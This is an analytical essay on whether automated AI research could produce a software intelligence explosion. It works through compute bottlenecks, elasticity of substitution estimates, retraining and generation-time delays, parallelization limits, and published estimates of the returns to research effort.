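
### How far intelligence can replace experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster would not produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would sometimes have to wait for results. But they think most people greatly overestimate this limit. A page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, lists several ways a fast thinker could get by with fewer or quicker tests.

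One way to avoid waiting for a new experiment is to notice that existing data already contains the answer. Some argue that careful thinkers could tell general relativity was right from Mercury's orbit, years before the 1919 eclipse showed that the sun bends starlight as the theory predicts. Einstein's history partly supports this. In 1911 he predicted about half the true bending, and he corrected the figure in 1915 by completing the theory, before anyone had measured the effect. But he could check the completed theory against an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had spent decades measuring.

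A laboratory can also replace a slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones run at the same time. If fifteen tests are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority result will be right 95% of the time. But if a drug behaves differently in a dish than in a patient, all fifteen tests done in dishes will share the same error.

An experimenter can also test many things together and work out afterwards which ones had an effect. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 trials on average. Instead, the experimenter can give each compound a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's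 number are 1. This takes ten tests, which can all run at the same time, but it works only if the compounds don't interfere with each other.

The same example shows the limit of these savings. Ten yes-or-no results can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, but nine can distinguish only 512. If all 1,000 compounds are equally likely to work, no system, however intelligent, can reliably identify the right one with fewer than ten such tests. To do better, it would need other information about the compounds, which must come from earlier measurements or from a theory that such measurements support.

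The Human Genome Project, another of Yudkowsky and Soares' examples, supports the reply that some facts can only be measured. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget because people kept finding better methods and equipment. Intelligence made each measurement much cheaper, but the project still had to read the genome, because its sequence is the result of billions of years of accidents and could not be deduced.

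They also suggest skipping tests and building something that works whichever of one's ten best guesses is right. Engineers do this when they add safety margins, and it makes sense when failure would have serious consequences. It works only if one of the ten guesses is right, which is hardest to ensure in a new field. Covering all ten at once may also be impossible, since a company can't train one model with ten incompatible recipes.

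The disagreement is mostly about how much of what researchers need to know they could work out from data they already have. In AI research, the TasteVal results suggest moderate savings so far, which seem to come from learning more from each experiment rather than from predicting its result. Future systems may do much better, particularly at companies that keep detailed records of past training runs, because researchers could use those records to answer questions nobody had thought to ask at the time. The records are less likely to settle how a new kind of model behaves at an untried scale.

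## How far computing power and waiting time limit the gain

Finding out how a new kind of model behaves at an untried scale requires training it at that scale, which takes chips and time. This is the main objection to the idea that automated researchers would speed up AI progress enormously. A company's automated researchers would all share the same chips, however many there were, and most would be waiting to use them.

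Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at about the running cost of today's systems, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. A company with 2,000 researchers and 200,000 chips for experiments would have 100 chips per researcher. With two million researchers, it would have one chip for every ten. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, which could leave fewer for experiments. According to Epoch AI, media reports indicate that experiments already used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, more than serving users and training runs did.

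### A ceiling on research effort

Economists often use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution to describe how two inputs combine:

effort = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is research compute, L is cognitive labour, and effort is the amount of useful research done per month. K and L are multiples of today's amounts, so both equal 1 now, as does effort. The weight a measures how much compute matters at the starting point. With a = 0.5, 1% more of either compute or labour raises effort by half a percent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other, and ρ is σ rewritten for use in the formula.

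Take a = 0.5 and σ = 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.43, and keep K at 1. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, all that remains is

effort = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) = 2^(0.7/0.3) ≈ 5.

So an infinite number of researchers would get only five times as much done. Most of the gain also comes early, since ten times the labour already gives 2.4 times the effort. The ceiling depends heavily on σ:

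| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a). Effort then grows without limit as labour increases, but slowly. With a at a half, it takes 100 times the labour to get ten times the effort. Above σ = 1, ρ is positive and L^ρ grows along with L, so labour can make up for any shortage of chips. The weight a also affects the ceiling, which at σ = 0.7 would drop from 5 to 2.6 if a were two thirds instead of a half.

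With ten times the labour, the values in the rows from 0.7 to 1 are fairly close together. An early speedup from AI researchers would therefore be weak evidence for or against a later ceiling.

### A number borrowed from factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the best-known argument for a low ceiling. It uses a σ of 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, Epoch AI argues, acceleration from software alone would fade before efficiency improved tenfold. Companies would then need more chips, and AI could speed up chip production only by spreading through the whole supply chain.

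Epoch AI reports that, of the software fields it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, with each increasing three- to fourfold a year. It also notes that programmers have automated much of their own work, with code libraries and lately with language models, but scientific progress has not sharply accelerated as a result.

Neither observation settles much. Money and talent have poured into AI, which would raise both compute and software progress even if software progress depended little on compute. The automation of programming has so far covered only part of the work, and by Amdahl's law the rest would limit the overall speedup whatever the value of σ. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests a more direct link, in which better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms,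 some of which turn out to be more efficient. This seems right, but it doesn't provide a numerical estimate.

Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research and could not rule out a value of 1 or more.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company bought the cheapest mix of compute and labour for the research it wanted to do. In that case

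ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r),

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 0.7 will use about 1.6 times as much compute per researcher. With a σ of 2.58 it will use six times as much.

Compute became much cheaper over the decade, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gave an estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58. A value well above 1 means that labour can replace compute, so limited compute puts no ceiling on the gain.

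Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so the input that matters is the number of such experiments a company can afford. A unit of compute got cheaper, but the largest runs grew so fast that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they probably couldn't do without these experiments. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

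The contrast survived most changes to the method:

| Data | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu regard these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it, and would put the ceiling at around 300. The standard error is 0.10, however, so the true value could easily be above 1.

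The data also include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The data on research compute are the weakest. *The Information*, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, even though they want to measure the effect of changing it. They acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

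Neither 2.58 nor −0.10 is a very reliable estimate. The useful result is that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Small experiments ease the bottleneck only if the fraction of the largest run's compute that they need keeps shrinking. If that fraction stays at a thousandth, for example, a tenfold larger run means tenfold larger experiments and a longer queue for chips. Chan and colleagues conclude that there isn't yet enough evidence to determine whether experiments have to grow in this way.

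### Ways round the shortage

Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, replied to Epoch AI in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that accelerates through better software alone, with the stock of chips fixed. Davidson thinks a figure from manufacturing is a poor guide to whether one could happen, because the studies behind such figures mostly cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. AI researchers can also test an idea on a model a thousandth of the size, and a factory that makes washing machines has no equivalent.

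The most obvious way to save compute is to run smaller experiments. Scaling laws show that this can work, and contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, who train a tiny model, ran short of ideas before they ran short of chips. But some methods fail in small models and succeed in large ones. Training on human feedback, for example, may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works well on GPT-4. A laboratory that tested only small models would discard such methods. More AI researchers could run more small experiments, but they would still need some large ones to learn which results hold in large models.

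Better selection of experiments has a stronger effect than the formula suggests. The ceiling assumes that K stays at 1, but choosing experiments well has the same effect as adding chips, which raises K. In the TasteVal tests, the best human experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5. If that held throughout a company's research, a ceiling of 5 would rise to about 11.6. This gain presumably has a limit too, because even a perfectly chosen experiment provides a limited amount of information.

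Davidson next replies that progress in AI reduces the compute that experiments need. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train and run a model of a given ability, the same chips can carry out twice as many experiments and run twice as many AI researchers. K and L both double, so effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the ceiling rises with each improvement. This is probably the most important reply, because it removes the assumption that one input stays fixed.

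Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs only while experiments on models of the same ability remain useful. If a company uses the new algorithms to train a more capable model, and then has to experiment on models that are just as capable, each experiment needs as much computing power as before. The company could instead stop making its best model more capable for a while and only reduce the computing power needed to run it. It could then run a growing number of copies as researchers, but they would be no better than the old ones. The gains may also be uneven, because a technique that reduces the computing power needed to run a finished model may not reduce the amount needed for training.

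Forethought responds to the claim that progress depends on near-frontier experiments by pointing out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could run fewer such experiments each year, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the decade. This is decent evidence against a σ close to zero, where no number of new researchers could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against a value like 0.7, because the research workforce grew a great deal in the same period. The number of experiments per company may not have fallen at all, since a company that spends half as much on experiments as on its largest run can afford 500 experiments at a thousandth of that run's size, however large that run is.

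The formula also gives strange results when applied to the past. It treats compute and labour alike, so at σ = 0.7 it also limits the gain from extra chips to fivefold when the number of researchers is fixed. Suppose the field once had a millionth of today's research compute and a thousandth of today's researchers. The formula, calibrated to today's conditions, implies that doubling the number of researchers then would have sped up progress by only 3%. That is hard to believe, because small teams in that period invented methods the field still uses. Someone who believes in the bottleneck can avoid this result by counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, since their number has changed far less. The objection is therefore a good one against the version of the formula that uses raw compute, but not against the version that gave Whitfill and Wu their low estimate.

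Davidson also finds low ceilings implausible. Economic estimates of σ imply ceilings between about 2 and 100, but he doubts that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by less than ten times, or even less than thirty. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if all researchers were as good as the top employee than if all were as good as the median one. A real company already has some of its best people, so raising everyone to the top employee's level would speed up its progress by less than six times, and the gain might not exceed a ceiling of 5. The survey also rests on eight people's guesses, and Davidson's own view is a judgement informed by conversations with researchers.

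He ends up with a σ between 0.83 and 1, and says the difference within that range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. By the formula, though, the difference is already large when labour has grown a thousandfold, which multiplies effort by 10 if σ is 0.83 and by 32 if σ is 1.

Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10% to 40%. Davidson defines the explosion here as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without new chips. At the recent pace of software progress, about sixfold a year, this increase would take more than six years. Fitting it into one year would therefore require an average speedup of more than six. That is impossible if the speedup is capped at 5, but possible if the cap is 32 and new ideas don't become too hard to find.

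### Training runs and retraining

Some waits would remain even if chips were plentiful. The longest is the training run. Epoch AI finds that the time leading language models spend in training has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because longer runs make little economic sense. On the current trend, companies would reach that length in about 2027.

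One reason is that a company that starts later can use better methods. Suppose efficiency improves at a continuous rate g, and a run can't use any improvement that arrives after it has begun. For a fixed finishing date and a fixed number of chips, a run of length T has effective compute proportional to

T·e^(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. At sixfold a year, g is ln 6, or about 1.8, so the best length is nearly seven months. If software progress became ten times faster, the best length would be about 20 days. A company in the middle of a rapid acceleration would thus have good reason to train for weeks instead of months.

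A company that automates its AI research might still have to train each new model from scratch. Davidson examines this constraint in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His median assumption is that, with research fully automated, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. That makes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer but still happens. This result depends on the company being able to spread the training over enough chips at once.

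A simple simulation gave a much larger delay. It starts when AI has just taken over all AI research, with software efficiency doubling every two to six weeks. The figures below are the months until capability becomes infinite in the model, though in reality some other limit would come first.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
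|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The two methods disagree because the simulation starts with long training runs and already very fast progress, while the 20% figure assumes that companies have been shortening their runs as progress sped up. Retraining would therefore cause the longest delay if full automation came as a surprise. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if runs still take about three months when it begins.

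Neither method counts improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools for the model or more efficient ways to run it. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could similarly avoid the delay by continuing to improve one model after its main training. They know of no direct evidence on how far this could go, or on how much slow processes hold back AI research in general.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

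Adding researchers may also fail to speed up progress because the work can't be divided among them. A factory with twice as many workers and machines can make twice as much of the same product, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would have. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models have left out part of this problem. They allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

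Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, a term that also covers software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once.

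What happens after full automation then depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in researchers, the older models are right about an explosion.
- If it grows more slowly than the researchers but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

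In AI research, Trammell sees two separate obstacles. The first is that some training calculations must wait for earlier ones. More chips therefore allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes faster chips or other technical advances. The second is that researchers need to avoid repeating each other's work. Automated researchers have an advantage here because they can share code and experiment logs and don't need years of education. But copies of one model tend to think alike. The nine Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision soon settled on a few similar ideas unless each began with a different direction. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together, after which raising the limit further becomes a separate research problem.

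Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell says forecasts need to include it, though he doesn't claim that it will delay an explosion. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed period and finding the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. This would test coordination well, but it would reveal much less about the effect of waiting time because NanoGPT runs are so short.

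### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at academic institutions were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. Limited compute came up in ten interviews, mostly as a choice between using chips for a company's own research and selling access to its models. One former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a company might prefer to keep its best models for itself and could move chips from serving customers to research, though this would ease the shortage only once.

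*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports earlier interviews that dealt directly with the bottleneck. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that 30 AI copies had replaced each person at their company. In this scenario, each copy was as skilled as that person and thought 30 times faster, so the company had 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on separate chips.

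Most of the five named the time taken by experiments as the main constraint. One said that their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. They disagreed widely about how much the copies could do about it:

| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | Gain from running smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2 years | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | More than from removing all bugs, itself 1.5 to 2 times |
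| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in about 4 months | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1 year | 15% to 20% |

The two researchers who expected the most from small experiments also expected the fastest progress overall. The five disagreed about how the speedup would change over time. The fourth thought that ten years of progress would take three or four years, so the speedup would fall from tenfold to about threefold. The fifth thought it would take one or two years, so the speedup would grow.

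These speedups run from 1.5 to 20. If they are used as the effort term in the formula, with a = 0.5 and 900 times the labour, they correspond to a σ of about 0.4 to 0.93. Epoch AI's σ of 0.7 would give a speedup of 4.5, which is higher than three of the researchers' estimates and lower than two. The comparison is rough, partly because the researchers were estimating all AI progress, including progress from buying more chips, so their views on software alone may imply a higher σ. They also came from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent people who expect fast progress. Even so, all five estimates were below the thirtyfold speedup that the formula gives at σ = 1.

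## How faster AI research could feed on itself through software

The five researchers imagined a company that replaces its staff with a fixed number of AI copies. But the copies would also develop their own successors. If the successors are better researchers, or cheaper to run, the company will get more research done next year than this year, and the speedup will grow. The speedup could also shrink, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

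### A model of the loop

Economists who study innovation often describe it with the equation

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) · E^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort, measured in researchers. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers speed up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and below 1 the rate less than doubles because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of constant size would improve the software by the same percentage every month. The larger β is, the faster that percentage shrinks.

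As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation it grows with the software. If better software halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β),

where c is another constant. The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β. The ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, is then above 1.

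Even when AI is improving its own software, diminishing returns can make each doubling in quality take longer than the last. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 1.5, and the software has just doubled in quality. The company now has twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 2.8 times as much work, so it takes 1.4 times as long.

Small differences in r add up over several doublings. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes four and a half months, which is about the recent pace:

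| r | First doubling | Fifth | Tenth | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10 months | 29 months | 11 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 11 days | 1.5 years |

The equation treats better AI as equivalent to more AI researchers. That fits improvements that make a model cheaper to run. When an improvement makes the model more capable, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption may be too cautious, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

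### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues' forecast of a tenfold faster pace within about a year and a half comes from this model, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Starting from four and a half months, the doublings take roughly 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months. The growth rate passes ten times its original value during the ninth, and all nine together take

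4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then the software is 512 times as good as at the start.

The 17 months depend on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated work should keep the speedup below twofold. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged, but the pace then takes about 32 months to rise tenfold.

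In another respect the calculation is cautious, because it starts at today's pace even though full automation would suddenly enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that workforce from the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate each day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, which is one working day for a person. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

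This estimate counts all the chips OpenAI uses to run models, including those serving customers. Its weakest part is the token count, which measures how much a model writes in a working day. A model that did the work as well as an expert might have to write far more.

The model isn't suited to a jump this large. At λ = 1.40, going from 2,000 researchers to 2 million would make progress nearly 16,000 times as fast overnight. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, and Chan and colleagues leave out compute and data. The 17 months are best read as how long the feedback would take if nothing else slowed it.

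### Estimates of r

The exponents are averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in November 2025. In principle, the method is to count how many times software efficiency doubled each time research effort doubled. If effort doubled every two years and efficiency every year, r would be 2. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by publications and covered computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models.

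The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is above 1. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Publications are a poor measure of research effort. Language models use residual connections, which draw heavily on computer vision research, so counting only language papers misses some of the effort behind these models. This omission biases estimates of r only if the uncounted research grew at a different rate from the counted research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, estimates of r based on company data alone would be too low.

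Growth in compute biases estimates of r in the other direction. Chips and software improved together, and some software improvements are only useful with many chips. The Transformer, for example, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in little ones. If developers had been stuck with the chips of 2017, the same research would have produced less progress. An r estimated from a period of rapid growth in compute is therefore probably too high for the loop that matters here, which has to run on a fixed stock of chips.

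Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate that includes compute, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. In continuous annual rates, software efficiency grew by 1.1 (about threefold a year), research compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. They weighted compute at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, and staff at one third:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This is close to 1, but it describes a company whose chips and staff are both growing. If the chips are fixed and only labour grows, a doubling of labour counts as a third of a doubling of effort, so the loop accelerates only if r is above 3. Equivalently, dividing their estimates by three puts every central value below 1, and the highest falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. The newer figure of sixfold annual growth in efficiency gives an r of about 1.6, or 0.5 after the division, which is still too low for the loop to accelerate.

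The division by three corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1, the value at which the formula in the previous section puts no ceiling on research effort. So the loop can fade even when enough extra labour could produce any speedup. Most of the disagreement about r is over Davidson's argument that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If he is right, the compute available for experiments effectively grows along with labour, and there is no reason to divide by three. If experiments have to grow along with the best models, the division is still needed, and three may be too small.

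### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of the same historical data would add little, and they propose three kinds of experiment:

- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover.
- Take algorithms that work in small training runs and see how many still work in large ones.
- Train models with chosen combinations of algorithms and data, to find out how much software progress comes from better data.

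A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI software research may produce good algorithms more easily than good data, though AI can also filter data and write new training problems.

Randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams would test the division by three most directly, but paying researchers to work with too few chips is expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests using AI agents as the researchers. A company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but about the right kind of research. Testing whether small-scale results hold at the frontier requires a frontier training run, and only a few companies can afford one.

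### Simulating the whole process

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes a simulation that includes both the jump at full automation and an eventual limit. It starts from the scenario that the five researchers imagined, with 30 fast copies in place of each person, but holds the number of chips fixed. Forethought ran the model many times, drawing three uncertain numbers from wide ranges:

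| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Historical estimates, adjusted for compute and for AI getting smarter |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | A million to 10 quadrillion times | Comparison with how efficiently people learn, and guesswork |

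As the software gets closer to its limits, r falls steadily to zero.

More than three years of AI progress took place within one year in about 60% of the runs, and within four months in about 40%. More than ten years of progress took place within one year in about 20% of the runs, and within four months in about 10%. These are years of overall AI progress. Forethought attributes half of overall progress to software, so three years of it require six years of software progress.

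Much of the 60% comes from the initial speedup. If software progress becomes eight times as fast, overall progress becomes four times as fast, even though the chips no longer improve. If r were exactly 1 and the limits were far away, the company would make four years of progress in the first year with no further acceleration. Feedback matters more for the 20%, because without it the initial speedup would have to be more than twentyfold.

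The probabilities depend on the chosen ranges. Forethought's r is above 1 in about 60% of cases, and someone who accepted the full division by three would choose a much lower range. The simulation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which rules out a hard ceiling from limited compute. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers. A more robust result is that thirty years of progress in one year looks out of reach without a new approach to AI, because it would take about thirty successive tenfold gains in efficiency.

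### The time it takes to go round the loop

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Mathematicians say that a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date has a singularity. Few if any researchers expect a real AI system to follow such a curve to infinity, but they use these curves because the early part might be realistic.

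The singularity depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous, but a company has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put the model to work before that improvement can contribute to the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the generation time. He shows that a singularity requires the improvements to add up without limit and the generation times to shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. For example, if the first generation took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, they would all fit into one year.

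The size of each improvement hardly affects whether a singularity occurs. If generation times shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount to A each time still produces one. If every generation takes at least a week, even very large improvements can't produce one, because at most 52 generations fit into a year and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. For example, if AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on, it would be about 300 times higher after a year, but it would not approach infinity on any date.

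Generation time also slows progress well before software quality would approach infinity. If the AI workforce improves only once every three months, when a new model is ready, Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β imply that the software becomes about 28 times as good in 18 months. A 512-fold improvement takes about 25 months, compared with 17 under continuous feedback.

Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum. Rewriting the software tools around a model can take seconds, but repeatedly improving the tools of an unchanged model would soon stop helping. Better training methods take months to pay off. He considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases:

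1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work. The generation time falls and the growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time stops falling. AI improves exponentially again, but much faster than before.
4. Some limit on the software, the hardware or intelligence itself slows progress down.

In this account, an r above 1 at the moment of full automation is a poor guide to how far the acceleration will go. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out a singularity, because later changes can always make up for a weak start or undo a strong one. He still counts a high measured return as evidence of an explosion, but wants companies to report their generation times as well.

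The choice of capability measure can mislead too. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model succeeded at every task of the kind METR tests, however long, even if it couldn't learn a new job. By contrast, switching between a measure and its logarithm can turn exponential growth into a straight line but can't create or remove a singularity.

Ord's analysis makes the most extreme outcome less likely but offers little reassurance about the others. A loop that settled at ten times the human pace would not reach a singularity or keep accelerating, but it would still produce a decade of progress every year.

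### A threshold before full automation

Most of these calculations start at full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress even if the number of people and chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest calibration it happens when

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better software) > 1.

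They set r at 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. To find how much better software raises capability, they use the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, in which scores rise 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 4.5 points each time it doubles. The threshold for research effort is then 1/6.5, or 0.154 per ECI point.

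The number follows from a single doubling of software efficiency, which adds 4.5 points to AI's score. At r = 1, finding the next doubling in the same time takes twice as much effort, so the 4.5-point gain must double the effort. Spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, that increase is ln 2/4.5, or about 0.154, per point. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

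Nobody has measured this directly, but Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from uplift, the factor by which AI tools increase a researcher's output. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear uplift for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. This gives (ln 4)/16, or about 0.09 per point, well short of the threshold. The true figure may be even lower, because people tend to overestimate their own uplift and because labour is only one input to research.

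The gap between the estimate and the threshold may be smaller than it looks. The estimate is an average over 16 points, so it would not show a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The threshold also depends on r, and if r were 1.5, in the middle of Ho and Whitfill's historical range, the threshold would fall to about 0.10, barely above the estimate.

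Crossing the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, efficiency could then at most double. The acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could become much better at optimising training code, which speeds up AI research, without becoming much better at work whose results are harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to be narrow in this way at first.

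### Adding better choice of experiments

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI leads to more research in only one way, by doing more work with each unit of compute spent on running AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn add a second way, in which an AI system that chooses its experiments better learns more from the same chips. TasteVal's compute multiplier measures this second effect. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 points before. The recent growth rate is ln 2/4.6, or 0.151 per point, almost exactly the threshold.

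Each path counts in proportion to its share of research spending:

rise in effort per point = γ × (share spent on running AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share spent on experiments that AI directs).

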